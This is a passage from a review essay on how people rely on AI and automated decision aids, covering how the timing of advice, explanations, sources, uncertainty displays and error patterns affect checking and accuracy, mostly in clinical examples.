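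The effect of changing the program did not differ significantly between experts and novices on any measure. De Vries and colleagues nevertheless interpret a medium-sized difference in the cases with wrong advice (*d* = 0.57, p = .21) as a sign that novices did worse with the less automated program, perhaps because they lacked the knowledge to test hypotheses well. A note to their table implies the opposite direction, and with 21 participants the result would be weak either way. The concern is still reasonable, because a program that only evaluates the physician's own ideas cannot help her with a disease she has not thought of.

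### Judging before seeing the advice

A simpler change is to keep the recommendation but delay it until the person has made a judgement. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested this in *To Trust or to Think*, along with two other ways of making people stop and think, one of which was to make them wait for the advice. The 199 participants had to choose healthier ingredients for meals with help from a simulated AI. These designs reduced over-reliance compared with immediately showing a recommendation and explanation, but participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most.

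Holmberg and colleagues doubt that the delay solves the underlying problem, because the program still selects an answer by a separate analysis. The person then has to work backwards from that answer to see whether it makes sense, and the judgement she has just made may affect how she interprets it. They argue that the delay changes only the order of the steps, so the degree of automation stays high.

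Judging first can also produce the opposite error. For the 26 patients on whom the physician and the program disagreed, it may help her keep more of her own right answers (*s*) but make her accept fewer of the program's valid corrections (*r*). *When Expert Advice Fails to Reduce the Productivity Gap* (Bouacida, Foucart and Jalloul, 2025) found something similar with human advice. Tournament chess players evaluated positions, then could revise their evaluations after advice from a stronger or weaker player. Good advice could have narrowed the gap between weaker and stronger players but did not, partly because weaker players lost more by sticking to their first evaluation.

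*Five Degrees of Separation*, by Cabitza, Campagner and colleagues, reports medical studies that show how large the loss of accuracy can be. In online questionnaires, 14 radiologists diagnosed past cases from knee scans, 44 medical professionals from electrocardiograms (ECGs), 16 orthopaedists from spine X-rays, and 256 specialists and trainees from endoscopy videos. The table gives the share of correct diagnoses under each arrangement, and a dash means the researchers did not test it.

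| Arrangement | Knee MRI | ECG | Spine X-ray | Endoscopy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician sees the advice with the case | 84% | 82% | – | – |
| Clinician judges, sees the advice, then decides | 77% | 66% | 88% | 80% |
| Second clinician decides if the AI disagrees with the first | 87% | 63% | 89% | 85% |
| Clinician alone | 76% | 54% | 79% | 77% |
| AI alone | 80% | 70% | 78% | 82% |

Two studies compared showing clinicians the AI's advice immediately with showing it after they had made their own judgment. In both, clinicians did better when they saw the advice immediately, by seven percentage points for knee scans and 16 for ECGs. When they judged first, they ended up less accurate than the AI alone in three of the four studies.

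These results are compatible with those of Buçinca and colleagues, who were concerned with people following wrong advice. In the ECG study, clinicians alone were right 54 percent of the time and the AI 70 percent, so when they disagreed, the AI was more often right and keeping the first answer was usually a mistake. Judging first is better suited to cases where people defer too much to an AI that is not much better than they are. It raised accuracy well above that of either alone only in the X-ray study, where the clinicians and the AI were about equally accurate.

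Judging first also takes more work, because the clinician judges every case twice. Cabitza and colleagues expect it to make people less dependent on the AI and preserve more of their skill. That might justify some loss of accuracy, but they estimated these benefits by reasoning, not measurement.

### Advice that nobody sees

The third arrangement in the table hides the AI's advice from the clinicians. If the AI agrees with the first clinician, that diagnosis stands. If not, a second clinician, who doesn't know about the disagreement, makes the final diagnosis. Cabitza and colleagues call this displacement. It was the most accurate arrangement for knee scans and endoscopy, and practically tied with judging first for X-rays.

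The physician who gets 80 of 100 patients right and the program that gets 90 right show why it can work. They agree on 74 patients, and both are right about 72 of these. A second physician, also right 80 percent of the time, judges the other 26 and gets about 21 right. The total is about 93, better than the program alone. In general, if *H* is the accuracy of each clinician and *A* that of the AI, and their errors are unrelated, the expected accuracy is

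*HA* + *H*(1 − *H*)*A* + *H*²(1 − *A*)

The first term covers cases where the first clinician and the AI are both right. The others cover disagreements where one of them is right and the second clinician agrees with that one. For the knee scans, where *H* was 0.76 and *A* was 0.80, the formula gives 87 percent, the same as the table. For ECGs it gives 64 percent, close to the table's 63 percent. This is worse than the AI alone because a second clinician who is right only 54 percent of the time is a poor judge of disagreements.

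Cabitza and colleagues obtained the figures for displacement by simulation, combining answers from clinicians who had worked separately. Displacement also benefits from a second human opinion, which the other arrangements lack, so its success is weak evidence that hiding advice helps in itself. The extra work is modest, though. The clinicians and the AI agreed on 68 percent of the knee scans, so 100 scans would need about 132 judgements, compared with 200 if every clinician judged twice.

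Displacement is hard to classify as either informing a decision or making one. The AI never recommends a decision to anyone, but its output determines whether a case is closed or goes to another clinician. If the AI and the first clinician make the same mistake, nobody looks at the case again.

### Assistants that talk and act

A classifier gives the same kind of output for every patient, whereas a language-model assistant can do different parts of the work within one conversation. The table places some of these parts on the older scales.

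| What the assistant does for a physician | Stage or level |
|---|---|
| Summarises a patient's chart | Acquiring and analysing information |
| Gives evidence for and against a diagnosis she names | Analysing information |
| Lists a few possible treatments | Level 3 |
| Recommends one treatment | Level 4 |
| Places a drug order once she approves it | Level 5 |
| Places the order unless she stops it in time | Level 6 |
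| Places the order and tells her afterwards | Level 7 |

A summary can affect a physician's decision even though it recommends nothing. If it leaves out an allergy, she may choose the wrong drug while believing that the choice was entirely hers. Like the highlighting in the air traffic experiment, a summary draws attention away from whatever it omits.

Whether an assistant informs a decision or makes it can also depend on what the user asks. *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026) distinguishes between board game players who ask an assistant an open question such as "what's the best move?", which leaves the choice to the assistant, and those who propose a move and ask whether it is good. The researchers adapted a published scheme for classifying what students say to tutors, but had to add a category for open requests for the answer. A physician can likewise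 ask which antibiotic to give, or name one and ask for reasons against it. A hospital that buys the assistant therefore cannot tell from the product alone whether it will inform its physicians' decisions or make them.

Many conversational systems do not recommend a final decision. Ziadeh and Knoche found that those for data analysis typically suggested next steps, and most offered several to choose from. Some also carried out steps, such as putting data on a common scale, without explaining how. Some users trusted the systems to do this, while others wanted to know which methods they had used.

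Once an assistant acts, the level of automation depends on what the person approves. A physician who approves each drug order separately is working at level 5. If she approves a plan and the assistant then carries out its 20 steps, she has made one decision, and the assistant handles the steps at level 7 or above. If each step has a 99 percent chance of being right and errors are unrelated, there is about an 18 percent chance that at least one step is wrong, and she would have to find the error in the finished result.

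The older experiments give mixed guidance on such assistants. In the Berlin experiment, only students whose aid had acted for them did worse after it broke down, which is a reason for concern about assistants that place orders. But Lorenz and his co-authors found that participants checked more when the aid would act unless vetoed. Those participants had to watch for only one kind of action in one task. A physician who receives dozens of approval requests in a shift may treat them as a formality, and her clicking "approve" doesn't show whether she read the order.

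## How opacity changes the expected effects

Opacity is the user's inability to see how an aid reached its output or how reliable that output is. A physician who approves a drug order without reading it may be careless, or she may have learned that reading it seldom shows whether it is right. Opacity makes the second explanation more likely. It is also one of Endsley's reasons for expecting larger losses from AI. But people who cannot make sense of an aid may ignore it, and then its errors do them little harm.

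### What a user may be unable to see

A user may not be able to see how a system produced an output, what the system is doing now, or how reliable that particular output is. Three systems that a hospital might use differ on each of these points.

| | Heart-rate alarm with a fixed limit | Image classifier | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| How it produced the output | By a simple rule, such as sounding above 130 beats a minute | By a calculation with millions of learned numbers | By a similar calculation, often with reasons in plain words that may not match it |
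| What it is doing now | Shows the current reading, though a silent alarm may be disconnected | Little to see, since it labels one image at a time | Hard to follow if it is searching records or placing orders |
| How reliable this output is | The user can take the patient's pulse | Often a score, which may be badly calibrated | Often no more than a confident or hesitant wording |

Automation that predates AI can also be opaque to its users. Pilots who lose track of which mode their flight computer is in don't know what it is doing, even though engineers wrote down every rule it follows. This problem rarely arises with a classifier that classifies one scan at a time. Its users struggle instead to know how it produced a label and whether to believe it.

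A language model can seem less opaque than a classifier because it readily explains its answers. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, argue that this reverses an older problem. Researchers used to look for explanations that would make people trust accurate but inscrutable programs, whereas language models give fluent explanations for answers that may be wrong. Some models also generate a long reasoning trace before the answer. The trace may not reflect how the model reached its answer, and OpenAI, Google and Anthropic appear to show users a summary of it.

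### What a check is worth

Opacity matters for the routine-failure trade-off mainly because it affects whether people check. Let *p* be the reliability that the user believes the aid has, however she came to believe it. Let *d* be the chance that a check exposes an error if there is one, *L* the loss from an error that she misses, and *c* the cost of the check, measured on the same scale as the loss. She gains by checking when

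(1 − *p*) × *d* × *L* > *c*

Suppose, for illustration, that *p* is 0.9, *L* is 100 and *c* is 5. If a check exposes 80 percent of errors, it saves 0.1 × 0.8 × 100 = 8 on average, which is more than *c*, so checking is worthwhile. If it exposes only 40 percent, it saves 4, which is less than *c*, and checking is not worthwhile.

The number of missed errors therefore jumps when *d* falls below one half. Suppose the aid really is right 90 percent of the time. In 1,000 cases it makes 100 errors, and a physician whose checks expose 80 percent of them misses 20. If her checks could expose only 40 percent, they would be too weak to be worth the effort. She would have good reason to stop checking altogether, so she would miss all 100 errors without being complacent.

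Clinicians don't do this calculation at the bedside, but the formula shows why an explanation can help or harm. It helps if it makes errors easier to find or checking less work. If it only makes the aid seem more reliable, it discourages checking. In the illustration, raising *p* from 0.9 to 0.95 cuts the benefit of a good check from 8 to 4, as much as making the check half as effective would.

### Transparency in older automation

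Wickens and his co-authors looked for an effect of this kind in their 2014 meta-analysis. They expected people to cope better with a breakdown if the display had shown clearly what the automation was doing. They found no detectable effect of display type on the trade-off, but their analysis had little statistical power, so they did not conclude that displays don't help.

*Supporting detection of hostile intentions* (Patton, Wickens and colleagues, 2023) tested this more directly. The 126 participants had to find which of six other ships on a screen was responding to their own ship's moves, either by hunting it or by shadowing it at a distance. An aid highlighted the most likely ship from the sixth move onwards and was right 87 percent of the time. Half of the participants also saw a sentence giving the reason, such as how many of the last 15 moves were consistent with shadowing.

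| | Without the reason | With the reason | *p*-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the aid, on a scale from 1 to 7 | 5.03 | 5.49 | .03 |
| Moves before deciding | 15.1 | 16.5 | .24 |
| Agreement with the aid when it was wrong | 68% | 74% | .39 |

The reason raised trust but changed no measure of performance. Accuracy with the aid was about 75 percent overall, well below what the aid achieved alone, and did not differ significantly between the groups (p = .45). People seem to have read the sentence, because they paused longer when it first appeared.

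Patton and colleagues suggest that participants may have been too busy remembering the ships' movements to use the reason, or may not have needed it. Once they had picked the right ship, they named its behaviour correctly 93 percent of the time. The sentence giving the reason also described only the highlighted ship, so it did not help participants judge whether another ship fitted the pattern better. They needed to know that to find out that the aid was wrong.

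This negative result is unusual. Patton and colleagues report that two reviews and a meta-analysis found that people and automation usually performed better together when the automation gave its reasons, but generally not when it showed only its plan. Displays also helped people notice the machine's failures in Bowden and colleagues' air traffic simulation and in the experiment that let people see the same surroundings as an AI recommender. Both displays gave people evidence about the task itself, which they could compare with what the machine had done.

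### Explanations that make checking easier

Early experiments on explaining AI advice were discouraging. In 2021, Gagan Bansal and colleagues found that explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's recommendation whether it was right or wrong, and helped no more than showing the AI's confidence. Some of these explanations, for example, highlighted the words that had most influenced the AI's judgement about a review's tone.

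Fok and Weld (2023) argue in *In Search of Verifiability* that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets people verify the answer. Suppose an AI labels a maze as solvable. Without an explanation, a person has to trust the label, ignore it or solve the maze herself. If the AI also draws the path, she can trace it and see whether it crosses a wall. But if an AI labels a film review as positive and highlights words as its explanation, she can't verify the label from the highlights alone. They may be real praise from the opening of a review that ends by calling the film terrible.

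They list 29 tests of explanations from earlier work:

| Did the explanation let people verify the answer? | Tests | Person and AI together beat both alone |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 5 | 5 |
| No | 24 | 3 |

In the three exceptions, people also beat both baselines when they saw only the AI's recommendation and confidence, so the explanations may have added nothing. Fok and Weld already knew the results when they judged which explanations allowed verification, which may have influenced their judgments. The five successes also came from tasks such as mazes and trivia questions, which may suit cooperation with an AI for other reasons.

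A small change in the question can remove the benefit of an explanation. If a maze has three exits and the AI has to name the nearest, drawing the path to one exit does not show that the other two are farther away. Fok and Weld expect that drawing the shortest path to each exit would help, though they had not tested this. Their expectation fits the ship experiment, where the explanation covered one ship out of six. It also fits diagnosis, where a list of findings that suggest an infection does not rule out a drug reaction.

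On this view, it matters little for a single decision whether an explanation faithfully describes the AI's calculation. A physician can use even a made-up justification if she can check it against the chart, while a complete printout of a classifier's numbers doesn't help her. Faithful explanations still matter to engineers who want to know whether a program will work at another hospital. Some decisions can't be checked when they are made. For example, no explanation can show a judge today whether a defendant will commit another crime next year.

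A more recent experiment, *Unveiling the hidden layer* (Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues, 2026), shows how an explanation might do harm. In it, 200 people judged whether each of 12 used cars was worth more than $15,000. About half saw how much features such as the brand had contributed to the AI's answer. The researchers altered the inputs so the AI was right only half the time. On average, the AI's advice led people to correct 0.6 wrong judgements and abandon 1.0 right ones.

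People who found the AI more transparent also trusted it more and held it more responsible for the outcome, and both attitudes were associated with following more wrong advice. When Matschak and colleagues controlled for those attitudes, perceived transparency was associated with following less wrong advice. They conclude that transparency has two opposing effects. That is plausible, but they randomly assigned explanations rather than perceived transparency, and people who are inclined to trust an AI may also describe it as transparent. Seeing explanations correlated only weakly with following wrong advice (.11) and hardly at all with following right advice (.04), and with 200 people neither correlation would be statistically significant.

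### Reasons and sources from language models

Language models give reasons by default, and many also link to sources. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, tested reasons and sources separately. They gave 308 people difficult factual questions, along with answers from an AI that was wrong half the time. The last column shows people's accuracy averaged over right and wrong AI answers.

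| What came with the answer | Agreed when the AI was right | Agreed when the AI was wrong | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

Explanations raised agreement with both right and wrong answers, as in the early experiments. Sources raised agreement with right answers and lowered it with wrong ones. Adding an explanation to the sources removed most of the drop in agreement with wrong answers, perhaps because people who have read a convincing argument see less need to look further.

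Some of the wrong explanations contradicted themselves. One claimed that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which is about half. People agreed with about 70 percent of the wrong answers whose explanations contradicted themselves, compared with 83 percent when the explanation was consistent. Only three of the twelve wrong explanations were contradictory, so those questions may have been easier for other reasons. Still, the result fits the view that people accept fewer wrong answers when checking takes less effort, since simple arithmetic exposes the error.

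The benefit of sources depends on people opening them, and 189 of the 308 people in this experiment never did. When the AI was wrong, people who opened a source were right 37 percent of the time, compared with 24 percent for those who did not, though the people who opened sources may have been more careful to begin with. The sources were also real and mostly accurate. According to *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, a 2026 review of earlier experiments, citations can raise trust even when they support the answer poorly.

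Making errors visible may not be enough if checking still takes a lot of work. *PaperTrail* (2026) describes an interface that links each claim in an AI's answer about research papers to the evidence for it. In a test with 26 people, the interface lowered their trust in the language model but did not significantly change how much they relied on the model. The researchers mention that several participants had little time to edit the answers. In terms of the formula, these participants thought the AI was less reliable but did not have time for the additional checks this justified.

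Palod and colleagues made it almost impossible for participants to check the AI's answers. They showed 125 high school graduates eight problems that most of them could not solve, taken from an Indian engineering entrance examination. Each participant saw four right and four wrong answers from a language model and had to judge which were right.

| What came with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers |
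|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| Full reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% |

They conclude that reasoning traces persuade people regardless of whether the answer is right. In their data, however, the traces raised acceptance of right answers by 15 percentage points and left acceptance of wrong ones unchanged. Their conclusion fits the one-sided argument better. Presenting both sides, much as evaluative AI does, was the only format that noticeably raised acceptance of right answers and lowered acceptance of wrong ones. But with 25 people in each group, each percentage comes from only about 100 judgements, and the fall in acceptance of wrong answers from 54.2 to 46.9 percent could easily be chance.

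### Stated uncertainty

A display can also show how likely the output is to be right without giving reasons. In principle this is very useful, because it tells people which outputs to check. In the earlier illustration, the aid is right 90 percent of the time and a check exposes 40 percent of errors. A physician who knows only the average should not check at all. But suppose that 80 of every 100 outputs are 99 percent reliable and the other 20 are 54 percent reliable. The average is still 90 percent, but the 20 doubtful outputs contain about nine of the ten errors. If the physician can see which outputs are doubtful, checking each one saves an average of 0.46 × 0.4 × 100 = 18.4 and costs 5.

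This works only if the displayed figure is accurate, and language models are often too confident. *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (2026) reports a test in which a model wrongly expressed certainty in 14 percent of uncertain cases when it answered in words, but in 80 percent when it gave a number. If the physician's display had the 80 percent error rate, it would point her to only four of the 20 doubtful outputs.

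Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, studied how people use displays of a language model's uncertainty. They gave 192 people without medical jobs eight hard medical questions, along with a model's answers, half of which were right. One group saw no uncertainty information, and the others saw it for the whole answer, for each step of the reasoning or for each word. Participants could open links in the answers or search the web.

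More detail did not make people more careful. Marking individual words raised agreement with the model from 67 to 73 percent. Showing uncertainty for each step did not change agreement significantly, but people who saw it opened fewer links and made fewer searches. Accuracy was between 62 and 66 percent in all four groups, with no significant differences. Villavicencio and colleagues think people may have used the step-by-step display to judge reliability instead of looking elsewhere. Relying on the display would be sensible if it were accurate, but the researchers deliberately kept the overconfident estimates that current models produce.

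If a program gives ten patients a confidence score of 0.9 and the score is accurate, one of its answers is probably wrong, but users cannot tell from the score which one. Palod and colleagues cite a 2020 experiment by Yunfeng Zhang and co-authors in which confidence scores helped people trust an AI to the right degree but did not make their decisions more accurate, because people could not tell right answers from wrong ones with the same score.

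### When people follow and when they ignore

If checking does not pay, a person can accept the advice or decide without it. The choice depends on how good she is on her own. To extend the illustration, suppose that deciding alone costs 5 in time, the aid is right 90 percent of the time, and a physician who finds an error corrects it. These are the average costs per patient, counting both time and errors:

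| What the physician does | If she is right 97% of the time alone | If she is right 80% of the time alone |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts the advice unchecked | 10 | 10 |
| Checks, and a check exposes 80% of errors | 7 | 7 |
| Checks, and a check exposes 40% of errors | 11 | 11 |
| Ignores the advice and decides alone | 8 | 25 |

Both physicians should check the aid's recommendations if checks work well. If checks work badly, the more accurate physician should ignore the aid and the less accurate one should accept whatever it recommends. Opacity enlarges the trade-off only for the less accurate physician. She still benefits when the aid is right, but the errors that reach her patients rise from two in 100 to ten. The more accurate physician makes three errors in 100 regardless of how the aid performs, because ignoring it avoids its failures but also gives up its benefits.

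The experiment by Kim and colleagues suggests that opacity can cause both over-reliance and under-reliance within one group of users. Most participants accepted wrong answers to questions they would have struggled to answer alone. But they also rejected about a third of the AI's correct answers when it gave only an answer, compared with a fifth when it added an explanation and sources. In their comments, 28 participants wrote that they had departed from the AI's answer because it came without an explanation.

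The prediction is different for a system that acts over time. If an assistant has been changing a patient's drug orders overnight and the physician cannot see what it has done, ignoring it does not protect her. She has to reconstruct the changes before she can take over, so this kind of opacity should increase losses after a breakdown, however skilled she is. Reliable highlighting helped in the air traffic simulation, which supports this prediction.

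When a program gives advice about separate cases, its degree of automation is a poor guide to how easily people can check that advice. A program that recommends penicillin is more automated than one that only diagnoses an infection, but if the patient is allergic, a doctor can see the error by looking quickly at the chart. Finding a wrong diagnosis from a scan may require a second specialist.

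## How the pattern of errors changes the expected effects

The best-known figure for losses under automation comes from cases where the automation broke down, but AI aids do most of their harm by giving wrong output while still running.

### Breakdowns and wrong answers

The average tau of −.34 for return-to-manual performance in the 2014 meta-analysis excludes wrong advice, which is the typical error of an AI aid. Wickens and his co-authors counted wrong advice under situation awareness.

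Their figure for situation awareness, −.29, also leaves out the air defence experiment by Crocoll and Coury, the icing experiment by Sarter and Schroeder and the targeting experiment by Rovira and colleagues, each of which gave people wrong output from different kinds of aid. In the published table, these experiments count towards routine performance but towards neither measure of loss. The pooled estimate of the harm from failures therefore omits the results that most resemble a physician's position with a diagnostic program.

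One experiment that Wickens describes tested wrong guidance. People steered a simulated robotic arm, of the kind astronauts use, past obstacles to a target. They worked by hand, by following a line on the screen that showed the path, or with an autopilot that followed the line. The guidance was correct in the first six trials. The seventh used wrong coordinates, so the line led into a table, and the warning of nearby hazards also failed. The autopilot gave the best results when the coordinates were right and the worst when they were wrong. The line improved performance in the first six trials and reduced it only slightly in the seventh.

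This result supports the trade-off for wrong guidance as well as for breakdowns. But an arm on autopilot keeps moving towards the table until someone stops it, while a wrong diagnosis has no effect until the physician acts on it. So the experiment is better evidence about assistants that place orders than about programs that advise. For programs that advise on separate cases, the return-to-manual prediction applies only to outages.

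### Types of automation failure

Gyrd Skraaning and Greg Jamieson, the critics who ran the control room experiment, think loose use of the word "failure" has confused the whole field. In *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2024), they argue that overly narrow or broad definitions limit what models of human performance can explain, and they propose a taxonomy. The table lists its categories, as summarised by van Paassen, Landman and colleagues in *Framing Automation and Human Error* (2024), with hospital examples added.

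| Type | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Elementary failure | One part of the automation fails by itself | The diagnostic program crashes |
| Systemic failure | Parts of the system work badly together | The records system supplies weights in pounds, and the dosing program reads them as kilograms |
| Interaction breakdown | The design does not suit the people who use it | The program switches to children's doses without showing it |
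| Human or organisational slip | People set up or use the system wrongly | A nurse silences an alarm by accident |

Return-to-manual tests simulate elementary failures. Experimenters have neglected some other types of failure. In their 2024 review of research on automated driving, Kanaan and Donmez found only two experiments with a systemic failure.

An ordinary AI error is hard to place in this table because the taxonomy sorts failures by their mechanism, and even the developer of a machine learning system may not know the mechanism behind a particular error. The developers of a classifier that is right 95 percent of the time expect it to mislabel about one scan in 20, so a wrong label doesn't mean the classifier has broken down. The error fits best among the interaction breakdowns, which include misleading advice. But if the scan came from a new type of scanner, the same wrong label could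 be a systemic failure.

Van Paassen and colleagues' scheme includes a more useful category for AI, the design-induced failure, in which automation works as built in a situation its designers did not foresee. When a panel blew out of a Boeing 737 MAX in 2024, the loss of cabin pressure automatically opened the cockpit door, as its designers seem to have intended, but the door slammed into a lavatory door and blocked it. A classifier used on images from an unfamiliar scanner fails in much the same way, because it runs normally and raises no alarm.

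A program can also err in two ways, by reporting an infection that isn't there or by missing one that is. Wickens and colleagues note that research on alarms had found false alarms to be the greater problem. *Quantifying Suboptimal Automation Use*, a thesis from Flinders University, tested this in simulated baggage screening with an aid that was right 95 percent of the time. False alarms did not reduce people's performance detectably more than misses did. A hospital therefore can't assume that an aid tuned to raise fewer false alarms will be safer to work with.

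How an error appears to people may predict their response better than its mechanism does. The number of errors that reach patients depends on how often they occur, whether users can predict them, how plausible they look and whether people make the same errors themselves.

### How often the aid is wrong

One can calculate the break-even point between two degrees of automation for wrong advice as well as for outages. Suppose a physician with a low-degree aid decides correctly in 88 percent of cases when the aid is right and 60 percent when it is wrong, while with a high-degree aid the figures are 94 and 30 percent. Using the high-degree aid instead would raise the physician's accuracy by 6 percentage points when the aid is right and lower it by 30 when it is wrong.

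Let *r* be the reliability of both aids, *g* the gain, *h* the loss, and *k* the harm of an error made on wrong advice, relative to an error made on right advice. The high-degree aid is better when *rg* > (1 − *r*)*kh*, which is the same as

*r* > *kh* / (*kh* + *g*)

If all errors do equal harm, *k* is 1 and the threshold is 0.30 / 0.36, or about 83 percent. If errors made on wrong advice do five times as much harm as errors made on right advice, perhaps because nobody is watching for them, the threshold rises to 1.5 / 1.56, or about 96 percent. In the table, harm equals the errors made on right advice plus five times the errors made on wrong advice.

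| Reliability of the aid | Correct per 100, low degree | Correct per 100, high degree | Harm per 100, low degree | Harm per 100, high degree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 82.4 | 81.2 | 49.6 | 74.8 |
| 90% | 85.2 | 87.6 | 30.8 | 40.4 |
| 99% | 87.7 | 93.4 | 13.9 | 9.4 |

At 90 percent reliability, the choice of aid depends entirely on how much worse users' errors are when the advice is wrong than when it is right. A trial that counted only correct decisions would favour the high-degree aid, even though that aid might harm more patients.

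By the same arithmetic, a physician who is right 80 percent of the time alone does better with the low-degree aid only if its reliability is above 71 percent, and with the high-degree aid only above 78 percent. These figures are close to the threshold of 70 to 75 percent that Wickens and Dixon reported in 2007, below which automation can be worse than none. The threshold depends on how accurate the physician is alone. One who is right 87 percent of the time would need a low-degree aid with a reliability of 96 percent, while one who is right 55 percent of the time would benefit from that aid at any reliability, as long as she still got 60 percent right when it was wrong.

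That last condition is the weak point of the calculation, because people adapt to how reliable an aid is. If Endsley is right that more reliable automation makes people less prepared to correct it, the losses in the illustration grow as the aid improves. For example, if users of the high-degree aid start checking it so rarely that they are right in only 10 percent of the cases where it is wrong, the threshold rises from 96 to 98 percent.

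Frequent errors are also less surprising. Wickens emphasises that people respond worst to the first failure because they do not expect it. This prediction is weaker for an aid that errs in one case out of ten, since a physician who sees 20 patients a day would meet about two errors daily. But these errors prepare her for later ones only if she discovers them, and a wrong diagnosis may come to light weeks later or never. The prediction also holds for rare kinds of error. If a program often confuses two common infections but overlooks a rare one only once in a thousand cases, experience with the confusion does not prepare anyone for the omission.

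### Reliability and difficulty together

An aid should matter most in difficult cases, where people know least on their own. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested this with a simple task in *Decision-making efficiency with aided information*. Thirty-six students in Taiwan judged whether shapes, some near the boundary and others far from it, were closer to a circle or an ellipse. They worked for an hour without an aid, an hour with an aid that was right 82 percent of the time, and an hour with an aid that was right half the time. They learned after every judgement whether they had been right.

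The more reliable aid raised accuracy on difficult shapes by about one percentage point over no aid, a difference that could be due to chance, and did not help with easy shapes. Accuracy depended more on whether the advice was right in each case. People were 8 points more accurate with right advice than with wrong advice on difficult shapes, and 4 points more accurate on easy shapes. Difficulty therefore increases both the benefit of right advice and the harm from wrong advice.

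Wrong advice also did more harm when it came from the better aid. People using the 82 percent aid were clearly more accurate when its advice was right than when it was wrong. With the 50 percent aid, the difference was not significant, presumably because people largely ignored the advice, though the aid still slowed them down compared with working alone. The greater harm from the better aid's errors fits Endsley's view that reliability itself makes people worse at coping with errors. It occurred even though the degree of automation was the same for both aids.

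The experiment probably understates the harm done by the reliable aid, because it excluded the four participants who most often followed the aid's wrong advice. They were right less than half the time when the aid was wrong about a difficult shape, and Zhang and colleagues took this as a sign that they weren't engaging with the task. That may be true, but people who relied too much on a good aid would make the same errors.

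Older research predicts that people follow wrong advice, and they are more likely to do so when a case is difficult. The effect should therefore be stronger for AI if its errors cluster in difficult cases. A physician can easily spot a wrong diagnosis of a broken arm, but if the program errs mainly on ambiguous scans, most of its errors will occur where she is least able to catch them.

### Whether users can predict the errors

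An aid that errs often can still be safe if its users know when to expect errors. Gagan Bansal and colleagues showed this in *Beyond Accuracy* (2019) with a game in which people decided whether to accept an AI's recommendations about objects. How well people did with the AI depended on more than its accuracy. They did better when its errors followed a simple rule without exception, because they could learn when to overrule it.

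In another paper from 2019, *Updates in Human-AI Teams*, Bansal and colleagues found that a more accurate version of an AI can make the human-AI team less accurate. Suppose a program misdiagnoses all ten children among 100 patients and is right about every adult. A physician who knows this diagnoses the children herself and gets eight of them right, so two errors remain. An update cuts the program's errors to six but scatters them among patients of all ages. She can no longer tell which patients to diagnose herself, and if she accepts every diagnosis from the program, all six errors remain.

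Language models made the problem more visible. In *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2023) gave 758 management consultants realistic tasks, some with access to GPT-4. The model greatly improved their work on most tasks. But on one task, which the researchers had chosen because GPT-4 would get it wrong, consultants with access were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the right answer than those without. The task did not look obviously harder than the others, so the consultants had little reason to expect trouble. Newer models would handle many of the tasks GPT-4 got wrong, but it is no easier to tell which tasks they will get wrong themselves.

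The second experiment by Zhang and colleagues suggests that it is hard to keep track of an aid whose reliability changes from one request to the next. Another 36 students judged the same shapes, but trials with the 82 percent aid, the 50 percent aid and no aid now came in random order. When the researchers analyzed right and wrong advice separately, the students' accuracy no longer depended on which aid had given the advice. The students seem to have judged each piece of advice by itself instead of learning which aid deserved more weight. They were also faster without either aid.

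A language-model assistant resembles this mixture. It may summarise a chart almost perfectly, then miscalculate a dose in the same tone and on the same screen. The comparison is imperfect because a physician can see that a summary and a calculation are different tasks, whereas the students could not tell from the shapes which advice would be wrong. Laboratory experiments that scatter errors at random let people learn how often an aid errs but not when. They may overstate the losses with an aid whose errors follow a pattern, but they represent an aid with unpredictable errors fairly well.

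### Errors that look right

People can catch an unpredictable error if it is visible and looks wrong. Van Paassen and colleagues use the two 737 MAX crashes as an example. The flight control software pushed the nose down because a faulty sensor indicated that the aircraft was pitched up too steeply. The sensor had given this reading since the start of the flight, while the aircraft accelerated and climbed normally. They argue that anyone who saw that signal during a normal climb would have concluded that the sensor had failed. However, the pilots' instruments did not show the signal.

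Wickens describes an air traffic experiment that tested a more plausible error. Forty-eight people with air traffic control experience used an aid that recommended how to keep aircraft apart. After a run of good recommendations, it gave one that resolved the intended conflict but steered the aircraft into the path of another. The standard display showed the aircraft from above, which made vertical conflicts hard to see. Half of the participants also had a display of altitudes, and they coped much better with the first wrong recommendation.

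Both cases suggest that an error's plausibility depends on what else the user can see. Language models learn to produce text that resembles good answers, so even their wrong answers look like good ones. The models are also often overconfident. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, people accepted more wrong answers when the explanation was consistent.

A selection effect may make this worse over time. Users report the errors they notice and developers fix those first, so the remaining errors are increasingly ones that nobody notices. If a program's errors fall from ten in 100 to four, but people used to catch seven of the ten and now catch only one of the four, three errors still reach patients. A lower error rate therefore doesn't by itself show that patients are safer. The older prediction of automation bias gets stronger with AI because such errors are harder to notice. The broken sensors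 of older automation often gave readings that people could recognise as absurd, if they could see them.

### Errors that people share

A wrong answer does the most damage when the person would have made the same mistake. Suppose an AI errs on 100 of 1,000 cases, and a physician who judges every case without seeing its answers errs on 150. If their errors are unrelated, she also errs on 15 percent of the AI's 100 errors, so they miss 15. If the same cases tend to be difficult for both, she may err on 50 percent of the AI's errors, so they miss 50. The number of missed errors more than triples, although neither has become less accurate.

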